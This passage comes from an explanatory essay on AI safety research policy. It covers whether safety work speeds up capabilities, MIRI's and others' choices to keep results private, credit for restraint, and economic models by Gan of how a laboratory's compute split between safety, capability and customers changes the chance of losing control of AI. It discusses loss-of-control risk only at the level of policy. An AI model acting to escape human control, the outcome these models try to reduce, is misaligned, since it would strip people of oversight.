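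This answers the charge of restricting science, but it doesn't show that research aimed at understanding adds less to capability. Ngo singles out Anthropic's early work on induction heads for praise, and that work guided the design of H3, a competitor to the transformer. Companies may take longer to profit from an explanation than from a training method, but they can still profit from it. The effect on capability matters less to Ngo than to other critics, since he isn't sure that speeding up AI is bad and worries more about researchers deceiving themselves.

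Another participant in the exchange, drawing on an argument by the researcher Wei Dai, suggested working on problems that companies have trouble noticing. An obvious fault, or a reverse salient in Hughes's terms, hurts companies' business, so they will fix it anyway. A safety researcher who fixes it early mostly lets them move on sooner, which leaves less time for problems that are harder to see.

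Someone replied that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to work on it without being alarming enough for the world to wait for a solution. Early work on such a fault could still reduce risk. The same person agreed that researchers make less difference on obvious problems than they expect, which is a weaker version of the argument. The advice applies best to faults that are holding up a product, as GPT-3's tendency to continue a question instead of answering it once did. Its drawback is that researchers find it harder to tell whether they are making progress on a problem that hasn't yet appeared.

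### Keeping results private

Researchers can also do safety work without publishing it. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the theory of alignment, adopted a policy of keeping its results internal unless staff saw a specific reason to release them. MIRI feared that a better understanding of intelligence could help others build dangerous systems. It also wanted to let its researchers think without worrying whether each idea was safe to share.

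By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders had lost confidence in the main research they had kept private, and in 2024 MIRI said it would prioritise policy and public communication. Outsiders can't judge whether the secrecy prevented any harm, because they haven't seen what MIRI withheld. There is little reason to blame the secrecy for the disappointing results, since MIRI's doubts were about the research approach itself.

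Chain-of-thought prompting is a better test, because the technique that was kept quiet is now public. Ngo writes that the pseudonymous researcher Janus knew about it more than a year before it became widespread. As he understands it, she didn't publicise it widely because she was worried about accelerating AI. Conjecture claims that the delay between the first discovery and public knowledge "drastically slowed down progress", but its post doesn't estimate the effect. Google researchers published the technique in January 2022, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, more than two and a half years later. Publishing a year earlier might have brought o1 forward by up to a year if each step depended on the one before, but it would have made little difference if o1 was held up by the need for better models or more computing power.

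In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan favor deciding case by case whether to publish, comparing how much a result helps alignment with how easily someone could use it to improve capabilities. They think most interpretability work is fine to publish, but suggest showing riskier results to a few people first.

Induction heads would have been hard to judge before publication. Anthropic's work on them explained how existing models worked, and a few trusted readers might not have foreseen that it would help someone design a new kind of network. Keeping the finding private would have prevented a small gain at most, since the resulting design, H3, added only a little to networks that also had attention layers. It would also have deprived other interpretability researchers of one of their most useful findings.

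Marks applies a different test to his own work by asking whether he would want every AI developer to know about it. If so, he reasons, he probably isn't doing the work mainly to help Anthropic beat its rivals. The test is good at detecting favouritism but poor at detecting whether work speeds up AI capabilities, because a researcher might reasonably want every company to have a method that makes them all both safer and faster. Preference training would have passed the test, since Christiano and his colleagues published the method for anyone to use.

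Marks admits in a reply to *What just happened?* that he has been publishing less recently, which he says may be a bad sign. Some of the work is too routine to write up, and some would reveal details of how Anthropic trains its models. Some also makes models more commercially valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who care more about winning the commercial race or who worry about speeding up competitors. Ngo, who had taken up Marks's comparison with weapons engineers, wasn't surprised, because he expected such engineers to have trouble publishing too.

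When a non-profit such as MIRI keeps a method secret, no company can put it into a product. Marks's problem is different because an AI company can still use its secret method in its own models. The company gets the extra capability, while its rivals' users miss any extra safety. If a rival would need nine months to rediscover the method, its users go without the protection and its products improve more slowly during that time. The secret may not last that long, because staff change jobs and take what they know with them, as OpenAI's former employees did with preference training.

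Secrecy makes most sense for a result that would clearly raise capability, that wouldn't protect anyone soon, and that few others are close to finding. The case for secrecy is weaker for a new test for deception, because other companies could use it at once and outsiders might find mistakes its authors had missed.

Marks would like governments or the companies themselves to require each laboratory to devote a substantial amount of computing power to research that it publishes. He sees this as a way to coordinate a slowdown and more investment in safety. Employees who wanted to publish could also persuade their laboratory more easily if rivals had to publish too. But the requirement would need an exception for results that mainly help capability, and somebody would have to decide which results those are.

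### Credit for steps not taken

Researchers who hold back an idea usually get nothing for it. Jan Kulveit belongs to the Prague group that kept quiet about ways to improve language models and then struggled to find staff and money. He says that researchers get about "zero credit for steps not taken". Funders see only that the group published less, so they can't easily tell whether it withheld a good idea or never had one.

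Kulveit thinks fame has the same bias. Many people admire Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and warned publicly about the dangers of AI. Kulveit says a more far-sighted Kokotajlo might never have joined the company, and then few people would have noticed him. Another commenter adds that outsiders usually can't tell someone who refused to join a laboratory from someone who couldn't have got a job there. But Habryka's impression is that, among the people he works with, having worked on capabilities at a laboratory hurts one's reputation, and theorists who stayed away are well respected.

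Ngo replied that groups that give credit for restraint, for example by noticing who turns down job offers, will achieve more in the long run. He doesn't mind if this keeps them small. Kulveit doubts that most people can keep refusing money and status. He thinks their beliefs shift until the well-paid option seems harmless or even helpful, so they rarely decide to do harm for a reward, and that being intelligent only helps them find better excuses. He would rather change the incentives than depend on self-sacrifice.

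One commenter suggested that a researcher could write down a capability idea and publish only its hash, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal what the text says. Once others had found the idea, the researcher could release the text, and anyone could confirm that it matched the code. Another person had considered doing this but thought that showing an idea was good would take a lot of writing, and perhaps experiments, for something the researcher didn't intend to pursue. A third pointed out that having an idea is a small part of making it work. People could also register hundreds of guesses and reveal only the ones that came true.

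It may be easier to take credit away from researchers for harm than to give them credit for restraint, because a published method leaves a record, while "anyone can claim to have not done stuff", as one commenter put it. A funder could ask for the questionnaire on capabilities externalities with each application and mark a project down for any side effect the applicants admit. But applicants would then have a reason to be less candid than Daniels-Koch and Freedman were, so the funder would need someone else to check the answers.

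Better incentives would have the most effect when a researcher is still deciding whether to develop a method or take a job at a laboratory. They would do little about a method that companies already use.

### Dividing a company's computing power

Even if careful researchers leave, a company can carry on with those who remain. Some proposals would therefore limit how a company divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In one example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at least 70% would go to customers and 25% to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

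*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines whether extra safety research should take compute from serving customers or from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, follows one company from the point at which AI can do all its software engineering to the point at which AI outdoes top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people lose control of AI. Gan takes both figures from an example by the AI Futures Project rather than estimating them, and also tries a 25% chance of losing control. The company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

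Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, K, which lowers the danger at every later stage:

danger = danger without safety knowledge × exp(−K)

The speed of learning depends on the share of compute that safety gets:

learning speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%)

Half of the learning comes from watching the models the company has released, which takes no extra compute. The other half takes compute and has diminishing returns, so quadrupling safety's share of compute from 5% to 20% makes learning only 1.5 times as fast overall.

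A regulator then limits how much customers can lose. In the main case, customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months. The table shows how much different uses of that sacrifice reduce the risk.

| How the company divides its compute | Share for safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Customers give up a constant share | 15% | 58% |
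| Customers give up more at the start | Over a third, falling to 5% | 51% |
| Capability research may give up some too | Varies over time | 50–51% |

Starting early helps because the knowledge gained provides protection from then on. Customers also lose less at that stage, when the company has less compute and weaker models to offer them. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, starting early lowers it to 14%.

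Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will eventually free. For the sacrifice in the table, it is better to take compute only from customers if they can use more than 63.5% of all compute once development has finished. If they can't, some should come from capability research as well. The case for cutting capability research is stronger for larger sacrifices, because each further cut to customers' compute hurts them more than the last.

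Cutting capability research also becomes the better choice if it uses more than 64% of the company's compute. According to Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Based on these figures, Gan concludes that the compute for extra safety research should come from capability research. But the other 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's actual share could be below 64%.

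In one version of the model, which includes the side effect critics complain about, a unit of compute spent on safety advances capability a fifth as much as a unit spent on capability research. Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.5% then makes capability research about 2% faster, and the chance of catastrophe is 58.7% instead of 58.1%. If the regulator knew about the side effect, it could use the time gained for more safety research and lower the risk by about five points. So the side effect does little harm in this model as long as somebody can turn the extra speed into extra safety. A company in a race might use it to finish sooner instead. The model also leaves out rivals adopting the method, which is how preference training spread.

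Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines whether a regulator can promise to limit both the danger in any month and the delay, which matters because a rival country might catch up in about a year. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so the company would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even with all its compute in safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of 17 of the 30 months available (the original 18 plus a year's delay). If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan could keep both promises.

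One possible plan is to spend a year only on safety research and then follow the original development schedule a year late. Compute quadruples in that year, so the original capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, but customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the version of the plan that loses customers the least value starts with only seven and a half months of safety research, and they lose about 4%.

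These results depend heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan set this productivity so that a year's pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, again following the AI Futures Project, so the model can't be evidence that a year of safety research would achieve that much. It also assumes that the company obeys, and that it keeps acquiring compute at the same rate while it earns less from customers.

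Limits on compute could slow every kind of capability research inside a company, including research by AI agents, which also need compute. They could also stop a company from using a safety advance as a reason to build stronger models faster. But they wouldn't prevent outsiders from reusing a published method, and a company could evade them by labeling capability research as safety research. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for internal controls and outside auditors but doesn't set aside a share of compute for safety.

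### What companies have set aside

Anthropic has already voluntarily made such a shift, moving staff and computing power to safety during its six-week delay. It had estimated that only about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, which is probably less than 5% of all its compute. The estimate relied on rough labels, and the company plans its compute as a single pool. In Gan's model, doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, so a transfer would have to be large or long-lasting to make much difference.

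The wording of such commitments matters. In 2023 OpenAI pledged its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Because that amount was fixed, its share of the total would fall as the company added compute. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, the pledged amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and OpenAI disbanded the team. An auditor could check such a commitment only if the company recorded how much compute went to safety, capability research and customers before and after making it. The auditor would also have to look at how the safety researchers used their share, because training a model to be a better research assistant could count as either safety or capability work.
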